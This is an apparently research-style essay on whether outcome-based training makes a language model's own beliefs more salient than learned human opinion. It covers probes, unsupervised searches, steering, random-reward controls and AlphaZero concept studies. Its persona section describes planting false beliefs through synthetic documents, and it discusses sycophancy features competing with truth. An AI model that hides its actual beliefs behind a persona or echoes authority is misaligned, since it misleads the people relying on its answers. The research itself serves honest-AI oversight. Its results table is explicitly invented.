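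That trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a later post introducing a revised version, reports that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models. The strongest model it covers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably scored close to a human. The post also notes that developers may target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, in later training, so a high score could come from practice on this kind of question.

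Some of the answers can also be identified as true or false from their wording. *judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, found that 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. A probe could therefore score above chance by detecting the word "No". The revised benchmark reduces the problem by pairing each true answer with one false answer of similar length and format where possible.

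The main weakness, which better wording would not fix, is that the corrections are as public as the mistakes. Lin and colleagues supported their answers with sources such as Wikipedia pages. A model that rejects the superstition about mirrors may be repeating educated opinion, so the item can't be used to distinguish the model's own belief from an informed person's answer. The labels are also somewhat noisy, since two outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 per cent of them, equivalent to 12 to 14 in a set of 200. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of those disagreements were the checkers' own mistakes.

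Better items have an answer that became known only after pretraining ended and that most people, including informed people, predict wrongly. One possible source is survey experiments like those in Smolin and Wilder's third field, where models read about two versions of an experiment and judged which would produce the higher average response. If the experiments were unpublished, no training text would contain the results. A researcher could first survey the public and specialists, then keep the items on which the model's answer differs from theirs.

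### Measure presence, location, salience and use

The question set should combine 200 of the disputed items with 200 on which people and the model agree. In each half, the model should believe "yes" on as many items as it believes "no". The model's beliefs and human opinion are then uncorrelated over the whole set, so the experimenter can fit a separate probe for each.

A refit probe, fitted with labels after training, shows whether a linear probe can still recover the belief from the trained model. Its accuracy must be measured on held-out questions. On the 200 disputed items, the belief label is always the opposite of the human-opinion label, so a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. A score of 0.8 for belief means 0.2 for opinion, and 0.5 means the probe predicts neither.

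A belief that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two early models. On one set of factual claims, the larger model's answers were 50.4 per cent accurate and the probe was 71.0 per cent accurate. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on that set. On the other sets, most disagreements arose when either the probe or the model was unsure. Liu and colleagues also warn that a probe's success or failure does not show whether the model uses the property.

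A frozen probe, fitted only on the base model, shows whether the belief is still in the same place after training. If the frozen probe fails and a refit probe works, training has moved the feature. Sturgeon and colleagues saw a difference of this kind after an intensive form of character training. Refit probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected, but the frozen probe did not. The text format and the layer must also stay the same. In their 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe fitted on plain statements still worked on chat-formatted ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but was no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30.

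To find the most salient feature, the experimenter runs a search without labels. The search can use Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The experimenter should run each search many times, with different random starts and prompt wordings, and count how many runs return the belief feature, the human-opinion feature, or something else.

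On disputed items, swapping a belief probe's "true" and "false" answers gives exactly the answers of a human-opinion probe. If the experimenter followed Burns and colleagues and kept whichever assignment of "true" and "false" scored better against the correct labels, a search that found human opinion could seem to have found belief. The experimenter should instead choose the assignment using the 200 undisputed items and keep it for the disputed ones.

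Steering tests whether the model uses a feature. The experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model answers, and records how the answers change. If the log-odds of answering "yes" are $\alpha b + \beta h$, where $b$ is the belief reading and $h$ is the opinion reading, the change in log-odds after a fixed push on $b$ estimates $\alpha$, and the change after a fixed push on $h$ estimates $\beta$. The two pushes should be equally large relative to each feature's normal range. If the directions overlap, the experimenter should push along only the part of each direction that isn't shared with the other. A push of the same size in a random direction shows how many answers change for reasons unrelated to either feature.

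This procedure measures salience by how often an unlabelled search returns the belief feature and by how strongly a standard push along that feature changes the model's answers. Both results are compared with the same measurements for the human-opinion feature. Probe accuracy is a check on whether there is a readable feature to compare.

The comparison needs a human-opinion probe that doesn't just detect truth, and Sturgeon and colleagues offer a way to build one. For each historical character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and others, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. A probe separating the two sets can't rely on truth, because every statement is false. The probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine -0.003). The same design would work with false statements that many people believe today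 and equally false ones that hardly anyone believes.

### What searches find before any human feedback

Farquhar and colleagues showed early on that an unlabelled search can return a prominent feature instead of the right answer. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt in a set of film reviews. The searches had classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance with the extra words. PCA mostly separated the prompts by which word had been added. Many CCS runs did so perfectly, while others that differed only in their random start did not.

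They then replaced the words with the opinion of an invented expert, Alice, whom everyone supposedly copied. The searches' output tracked whether Alice liked the film, which suggests they had found a feature for human opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. The prompt contained Alice's verdict and then a proposed answer, so the searches might only have detected whether both used the same word, "positive" or "negative".

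A less obvious version avoided that problem. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The final example left out her answer. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and a clustering method mostly predicted the correct topic. The feature a search finds therefore depends on the method and its random start as well as on the model.

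Farquhar and colleagues also found that PCA and the clustering method did better with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA questions when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. An experimenter who changed the prompt after training could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in salience.

Canavan and colleagues ran the broader test in February 2026. For the experiments on competing features they used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had received no human feedback or other later training. They took school maths problems from a standard set called GSM8K and gave the model two solutions to each, one correct and one incorrect. The model had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. One solution, chosen at random, then received an extra feature:

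- In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that the writer was unsure but that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions.
- In the punctuation version, one solution had additional exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- In the tense version, one solution was in the past or future tense.

None of these features was related to which solution was right. The researchers compared several ways of getting an answer. They prompted the model with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with examples carrying the model's own earlier labels. They also fitted probes with CCS or PCA, and trained a probe on an easy labelled task (whether one number is larger than another) before applying it to the maths. In other tests, they combined CCS with the easy task or pooled the predictions of 128 or 256 probes. Prompts and probes given correct labels provided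 an upper limit.

Mentioning the professor's answer in the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and changing the tense by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the professor is the most salient of the three features, so methods are more likely to find it instead of truth.

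That is a hypothesis about why accuracy fell. The professor's choice was random, so a method that followed only the professor would be right half the time. A smaller fall could come from a method that followed a mixture of the truth and agreement with the professor. A model that isn't sure of its arithmetic might also reasonably treat the professor's answer as evidence, and its belief would then change along with its answer. A disagreement set should therefore leave out cues about who thinks what unless the experiment is about those cues.

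The result is still an important baseline because, even in a model not yet trained for approval, agreement with an authority competed with truth strongly enough to mislead most methods. If a search on an RLHF model finds an agreement feature, the same search has to be run on its base model to tell whether RLHF made that feature the most salient or whether it already was.

The clearest case of another feature being more salient than truth came from LIAR, a set of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers followed it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, the answers still matched political leaning better than correctness for every method except pooled PCA probes. In Civil Comments, a set of remarks from news sites, all but one of the methods without labels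 for the task matched toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. These results show that another feature can be more salient than truth, but they don't show that human opinion is, because neither political leaning nor toxicity is a measure of what people think is true.

Canavan and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA did much worse when every maths solution in their training set was correct, which is a reason to balance the "yes" and "no" answers. In a separate experiment, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. Every method that had no labels for the task was about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths, so the experimenter should remove questions without a definite answer instead of relying on a low score to identify them.

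A search can also work from what a model predicts, without looking at activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels $D$ that scores highly on

$$U(D) = a\,\mathcal{P}(D) - I(D)$$

$\mathcal{P}(D)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives each label given all the others, $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and $a$ sets their relative weight. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

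With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, ICM did as well on TruthfulQA as training on the correct labels. Popular mistakes could also have formed a coherent set, so the correct answers were evidently the easier pattern for the model to find on those questions. But the correct answers were also public knowledge, so the pattern could have been informed human opinion. ICM failed on the invented preference for poems about the sun, which shows that it can miss a pattern the model can detect if that pattern isn't salient. If outcome training makes the model's beliefs more salient, ICM's labels on the disputed items should match those beliefs more often after training than before.

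### Train four copies of the same base model

A change after outcome training might have come from the questions, from practice at answering them, or from the updates themselves. To separate these causes, the experimenter trains copies of one base model on the same questions, none of which appear in the test set:

- Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers shows what the model gains from reading the facts.
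- A random reward shows what happens when the model practises answering but its rewards contain no information.
- An approval reward comes from people who have not seen the answer key, or from a reward model trained on their ratings.
- An outcome reward comes from the facts.

The training questions must include some that raters tend to get wrong, since otherwise the approval and outcome rewards would be nearly the same. All four copies should receive the same number of updates. A fifth copy that imitates only its own correct answers would also be useful, because that method did almost as well as reinforcement learning in the factual recall experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

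A control run with random rewards is needed because random rewards have produced large gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, describes the best-known case. On the MATH-500 set of maths problems, correct rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Without the random run, a researcher could have credited the whole gain to learning from outcomes. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse.

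One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one from early in the next stage, which used more selective and task-focused text. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

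The starting point affects the result even when the training data and rewards are identical, so comparing an outcome-trained model from one family with an RLHF model from another would not be informative. Results also vary between runs. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, one run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. So a single random-reward run could make the control look either harmless or as strong as outcome training.

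Random reward leaves another difference between the copies, which practise different things once rewards start to shape their answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) deals with this by using the yoked design from animal experiments, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. Two copies of a small Qwen3 model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy was rewarded mostly when it gave a particular sequence of answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it chose. Over eight such pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the other copies.

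In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers later learned a new task faster, but it had also practised different answers from the other copy. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment with the answers fixed in advance. Both copies trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, and only the link between answer and reward differed. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers still learned faster.

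For the belief question, the experimenter could sample answers from the base model once and train two copies on them. One copy would receive rewards for correct answers, and the other would receive the same number of rewards at random. Any consistent difference between them would come from the information in the outcomes. Because the answers are fixed, the copies can't change their own training data as they improve, as a model normally would, so the four ordinary runs are still needed.

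### Separate the model's beliefs from its persona's

Another alternative to the belief feature is that a model may represent both what is true and what the Assistant character believes, and answer with the character's view. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by giving the character a mistaken belief that contradicts what the model has learned.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents. In one run, the documents described Qwen3 as wrongly believing that lipoic acid is not a cofactor (a helper molecule) for an enzyme, but none showed Qwen3 making the mistake. The researchers asked the model eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the chemistry, under several system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). If the model is predicting its character, it should make the mistake when the prompt calls it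 Qwen and avoid it when the prompt calls it Claude. If the model and its character share the same knowledge, the name should make no difference.

Under every prompt, the model learned what Qwen3 was supposed to believe. It made the chemical mistake more often when the prompt called it Qwen, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play as Qwen. The effect was much weaker for mistakes that could hurt a user, such as one about how a toxic gas forms. The effect disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them. They concluded that the model behaves to some extent like a predictor of its character but is mostly the character itself.

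The prompt itself could cause part of the effect, because a model may read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as the documents describe. The researchers propose training the identity into the model so that the test needs no system prompt. Familiar mistakes also make poor test questions. When the documents said that Qwen3 thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model made the mistake just as often when it was called Claude.

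In the control design, every copy would take this test before and after its reward training. If outcome training gives the model's own belief more influence, the model should make the mistake less often under the Qwen prompt but still be able to report that Qwen3 is supposed to make it. Reading the belief probe under both names would add another check. If the reading stays the same while the answer changes, that suggests the model is voicing its character's view, whereas a reading that changes with the name suggests the probe is measuring the character's belief.

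### Read the results

The table below shows invented results for 200 disputed items. The experimenter runs 50 unlabelled searches. They also apply a standard push along the belief or opinion direction, against the model's current answer, and count how many of the 200 answers flip. The top row is the base model, for which the frozen and refit probes are the same. Each other row is a possible result after training.

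| Result | Answers matching belief | Refit probe AUROC | Frozen probe AUROC | Searches finding belief | Answers flipped by belief / opinion push | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 15 | 30 / 70 | Belief is readable, but opinion has more influence |
| After, case A | 140 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 38 | 75 / 35 | Belief has become more salient |
| After, case B | 140 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 37 | 72 / 36 | Belief has become more salient and its direction has moved |
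| After, case C | 140 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 15 | 30 / 70 | Answers have changed for another reason, such as a shortcut |
| After, case D | 82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 15 | 30 / 70 | Belief is easier to read with labels but no more salient |
| After, case E | 140 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 9 | 20 / 25 | Answers follow belief, but linear probes can hardly read it |
| After, case F | 40 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4 | 15 / 110 | Human opinion has become more salient |

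Only cases A and B support the outcome hypothesis. In case E, the one that worried Christiano, the model acts on beliefs that have become hard to connect to sentences. Someone who looked only at the answers could not tell cases A, B, C and E apart.

The belief labels come from the base model, so the experimenter must check whether they still hold after training. If the trained model's own belief has changed on 30 of the 200 items, those items show learning, and the comparison of salience should use the other 170.

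If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the change from 80 to 140 would be about 9 or 10 items, so a rise of 60 is very unlikely to be chance, but a rise of 15 could be. The 50 searches all use the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. The experimenter needs several complete runs with each reward to measure that. Schulz's eight pairs all pointed the same way, which would happen by chance only once in 128 such experiments.

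Comparing case A with the other copies shows how much of its rise from 15 to 38 is due to training on outcomes. If searches on the random-reward copies found belief 33 times out of 50, most of the rise would come from training on the model's own answers, whatever the reward. If searches found it 16 times in those copies and 36 times in the fine-tuned copies, fine-tuning on correct answers would be enough to explain the change, and reinforcement learning would add little. The outcome hypothesis would be best supported if only the outcome-trained copies rose to 38 and the approval-trained copies stayed at 15 or fell.

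## Look at systems trained on outcomes alone: chess and Go

Chess and Go programs that learn only from wins and losses are the extreme case of outcome training. The rules determine who wins, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and researchers can leave human games out of training. They can also train a second network to copy human moves and use it as a control in the test on Go systems that Christiano suggested.

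### Predicting the professional's move and predicting the winner

Google DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. Its network looks at the board and produces a probability for each move and a value $v$ between -1 and 1, which estimates who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search usually selects stronger moves than the network would alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to minimise

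$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and -1 otherwise, $\pi$ is the search's move probabilities, $p$ is the network's, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Nothing in this formula refers to a human move.

For comparison, they trained a network with the same design on human games from an online server, replacing $\pi$ with the move the person played. They tested both kinds of network on professional games. The error below is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual result, scaled so that predicting even odds for every game would give 0.25.

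| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Trained by self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play networks were better than the imitation network at predicting who would win, but worse at predicting what professionals would play. (One sentence in the paper reverses the finding about winners, but the measured errors support the result given here.) The self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

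The outcome hypothesis would predict this pattern if the professional's move stands for human opinion and the value for the network's own belief. Neither match is exact. A professional who is short of time may play a safe move while believing another is better. To avoid overfitting, Silver and colleagues also gave the winner term a hundredth of its normal weight when training the imitation network, and this may explain part of its larger error.

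More outcome training didn't move the network steadily away from human play. The 40-block network trained for much longer than the 20-block one and matched professionals' moves slightly more often, although it was also larger. During the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

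### Outcome training that starts from human games

The original AlphaGo is closer to a language model, because it imitated people first. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), its imitation network predicted 57 per cent of human moves. The researchers then trained a copy of that network on the results of games against earlier versions of itself. The trained copy won 80 per cent of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, without any search. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that an imitation network won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

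*Learning to Play* also reports that the imitation network spread its choices over a wider range of good moves, while the outcome-trained network concentrated on the single best one. We can't tell from an 80 per cent win rate whether training gave more influence to a judgement the network already had or taught it a new one.

AlphaGo Master, a later version, used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games. It beat top professionals 60-0 online, so starting with imitation didn't limit it to human-level play. It lost 89-11 to the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, but Master also used handcrafted features that Zero did not, so the loss doesn't show that human data made Master weaker.

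### Human concepts reappear without human games

AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, again without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether its network represented the concepts people use. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and fitted linear probes to the activations at every layer, for many checkpoints over a million training steps. They trained the probes to predict parts of the position score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They also tested for 116 concepts of their own, including whether a pawn is pinned to the king.

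They fitted the same probes to the raw board and to a network with random weights, to separate what the trained network had computed from what was already easy to read. Many concepts stayed hard to read until about 32,000 training steps. After that, probe accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth of 20.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from a handful of these concepts. Material (the worth of the pieces on the board) and space began to matter by 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights on the different pieces had approached their values in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results, and he also judged that the program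 learned about material first and king safety later.

AlphaZero's training did not reward it for thinking in human terms, so these concepts probably appeared because they help predict who wins. Sharing a feature with people is therefore weak evidence that a model copied it from them.

AlphaZero's network matched human concepts only partly, and for some concepts the match got worse. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. A probe could read the concept of imbalance from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and imbalance had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's value estimate. A human-opinion feature in a language model could likewise remain readable in some layers but have little effect on the answer.

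Some apparent probe errors may arise because the network evaluates the position better than Stockfish's scoring function does. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead in such positions, while Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to because Stockfish's search does.

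These results are correlations, since the researchers didn't change the activations along any of the directions to see whether the moves changed. When they broke the activations into parts without using labels, most of the parts in later layers remained unexplained. This method comes closer to testing salience than the labelled probes do, and it gave less support to the idea that human concepts are salient.

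AlphaZero's openings also show that a strong preference after outcome training needn't reflect a judgement that the alternative is worse. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts rate two of Black's replies as equally good. Two training runs gave one of these replies, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent, while another two gave the alternative 89 and 86 per cent.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) includes a comparison with imitation, which the AlphaZero study lacks. It applied the same kind of linear probe to two Go networks, one trained to imitate people and one trained by reinforcement learning. The probes predicted which Go terms appeared in people's comments on a position. Of the 12 terms with published comparisons, seven were easier to read from the reinforcement learning network, four were equal and one was slightly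 harder. The AUROC for "ko", a repeating capture, was 0.86 for the reinforcement learning network and 0.80 for the imitation network, while "joseki", a standard corner sequence, scored 0.87 in both. Training on outcomes evidently doesn't have to make human vocabulary harder to read from a network, though these two networks were built separately and may differ in more than their training objective.

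Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a steeper decline with depth. In a 270-million-parameter chess transformer, early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. A difference between the layers of one network doesn't show the effect of its training signal. Later layers may encode human concepts less accurately because they are involved in choosing a move.

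### Teaching grandmasters what human games lack

AlphaZero may also have concepts that people don't. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line it rejected. It uses as few activations as possible to find a direction along which positions in the chosen line score higher than those in the rejected one. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post, connects this with Burns's argument for searching superhuman systems without human labels. Unlike CCS, the AlphaZero method uses the system's own preference as a label. It can find a reason AlphaZero favours a plan, but it doesn't test whether the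 plan is sound.

The researchers then filtered the candidates:

- They searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late.
- They trained an earlier, weaker checkpoint on examples of each concept and tested it on unseen examples. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the main directions in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and then from those on human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

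The last filter measures novelty relative to how grandmasters play, so a concept could pass even if grandmasters understood it but rarely used it.

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Three grandmasters' scores out of 12 rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, and the fourth's rose from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

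In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to stand better after a queen sacrifice several moves later that would otherwise have lost.

The study counts an answer as correct if it matches AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. There was no comparison group of grandmasters taught with random positions, and the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept.

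Even so, the study is evidence against the strongest form of Christiano's worry, that people won't be able to access anything a system learns without human text. The method found usable directions in a network trained without any text, and experts seem to have learned something from the examples. The concepts were harder to put into words, and though the researchers could describe the individual plans, they conceded that it wasn't obvious what united them into one concept.

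### Maia and the human move

Maia, by contrast, is a customised version of AlphaZero that trains on human games and predicts the move a person will play, which may not be the best one (*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, 2020). Its developers also extended their methods to predicting human mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that Maia matches human moves much more often than earlier engines do, and that its developers can tune it to a chosen level of skill.

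Maia consists of nine models, each trained on players at a different level, with ratings from 1100 to 1900. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces them with a single model, trained on 169 million games, that covers different skill levels. One network can therefore represent several human answers to the same position, much as a language model may represent both popular and expert opinion. A probe that matches the 1900-rated player's choice better than the 1100-rated player's may have found the network's prediction of what a stronger human would play, rather than its own judgement.

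A change that makes a system play better can also make it better at predicting human moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined search with a penalty for departing from the choices of a network trained to imitate human players. In chess and Go, the combination predicted human moves more accurately and played better than imitation alone. Human players also look ahead, so some search helps to predict their moves.

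In an idealised version of this method, the penalty works like the penalty for drift in language-model training. Suppose people play one move three times as often as another, but the less popular move is worth 0.1 more. A penalty of 0.1 makes the two moves almost equally likely, while a penalty of 0.02 makes the better move about 50 times as likely as the popular one.

### What doesn't carry over to language models

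AlphaZero was never trained to predict human moves, so nothing in its training pushed it to form a feature for human opinion. Its success shows that training on outcomes alone can produce an accurate evaluation. But a language model has already learned human views before it is trained on outcomes, and AlphaZero's success doesn't show that this training would make the model's own evaluation more salient than those views.

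AlphaZero's judgement is also much easier to locate than a language model's. Training fits its value output directly to the game's winner, so researchers know where to read its estimate. A language model usually has no such output. Game programs also don't produce language. The chess probes worked because people had already written functions that score a position for king safety or threats, and such functions rarely exist for disputed claims about the world. Burns's concern that MuZero's concepts might never connect to words therefore remains open.

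The reward in these games is exact and plentiful. AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games, and by the end its preferred move differed from the professional's in about half of the test positions. The games therefore constantly tested human habits against alternatives, whereas a language model may train mostly on questions that nobody disputes. Even an exact reward has limits, because the value network learns to predict how games between copies of itself end, and training may not correct a mistake that both copies make.

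Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also comes from the search it runs using its network. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player should win about 75 per cent of games, the network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program with search 5,185. A language model that works out an answer in its written reasoning may similarly have no belief for a probe to find before the reasoning begins.

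A closer test would start from a network like Maia, which imitates human players, and continue its training on wins and losses. The original AlphaGo was trained in that order, but the reported comparisons cover its moves and wins, not the features inside the network. Chess positions would be easy to label, since databases record the moves that players of each rating choose and a strong engine can identify better ones. Measuring the network's features before and after the outcome training would show whether the human move lost influence inside the network or was only chosen less often.

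## Compare a language model's features before and after outcome training

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model learns human views before outcome training starts, so the outcome hypothesis concerns features that already exist by then. Several research groups have measured features before and after outcome training, or at several points during it, to see which features training adds, whether the directions of existing features change, and whether correct answers become easier to identify from the activations. None separated the model's own beliefs from human opinion, but their results show what kinds of internal change outcome training tends to make and how a before-and-after comparison can mislead.

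### New features or old ones with new weights

Training could strengthen a feature that the base model already has, or it could build new features that replace it. The outcome hypothesis predicts the first. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of change. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems. They trained one copy of each model with GRPO, rewarding final answers that matched the key, and the other with supervised fine-tuning, to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

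They then compared the copies using a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. It works in four steps:

1. The base, fine-tuned and GRPO models read the same text, and the researchers record each model's activations at its middle layer.
2. An encoder combines the three sets of activations into one list of feature strengths.
3. A separate decoder for each model tries to rebuild that model's activations from the list.
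4. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations and penalises the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token.

In symbols, with $a^{(i)}(x)$ for the activations of model $i$ on token $x$,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{(i)}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$$

where $f$ is the list of strengths, $\hat{a}^{(i)}$ is the rebuilt activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

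The three models share the strengths $f$, so any difference between them has to appear in the decoders. For feature $k$, each decoder has a vector $w_k^{(i)}$ that the feature adds to that model's activations. The model attribution score measures how much of the feature belongs to one model. For the GRPO model, $R$, it is

$$\text{MAS}_R = \frac{\lVert w_k^{(R)}\rVert_1}{\lVert w_k^{(O)}\rVert_1 + \lVert w_k^{(S)}\rVert_1 + \lVert w_k^{(R)}\rVert_1}$$

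where $O$ is the original model, $S$ is the fine-tuned one, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the vector. A feature that is equally strong in all three models scores one third, and a feature found only in the GRPO model scores 1.

A belief could gain influence if its reading grew or if later layers gave that reading more weight, but this score can detect only the first change. Suppose again that the log-odds of answering "yes" are $\alpha b + \beta h$, where $b$ is the belief reading and $h$ is the human-opinion reading. If GRPO doubled $b$ and fine-tuning left it unchanged, the belief feature would score $2/(1+1+2) = 0.5$ for the GRPO model. If GRPO instead doubled the weight $\alpha$, the middle-layer activations would not change and the score would stay at one third.

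The base model and its trained copies shared most features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features found almost only in the fine-tuned copy, while GRPO produced far fewer such features. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly preserves and reweights features the base model already had. They found the same contrast between the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

But reward may not fully explain the contrast. The fine-tuned copies imitated another model's writing, while the GRPO copies learned from their own. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate 50 times GRPO's. Comparing the GRPO copies with a copy fine-tuned on its own correct answers, at GRPO's learning rate, would show how much of the difference is due to the reward.

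The researchers also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints. The 50 features most specific to the fine-tuned copy stayed much the same through training, while those most specific to the GRPO copy kept changing until near the end. This finding is less secure because it depends on matching features between the crosscoders, and the researchers warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features.

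The trained copies also differed in how well they answered questions outside mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Question set | Qwen3-4B base | After SFT | After GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B base | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
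| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
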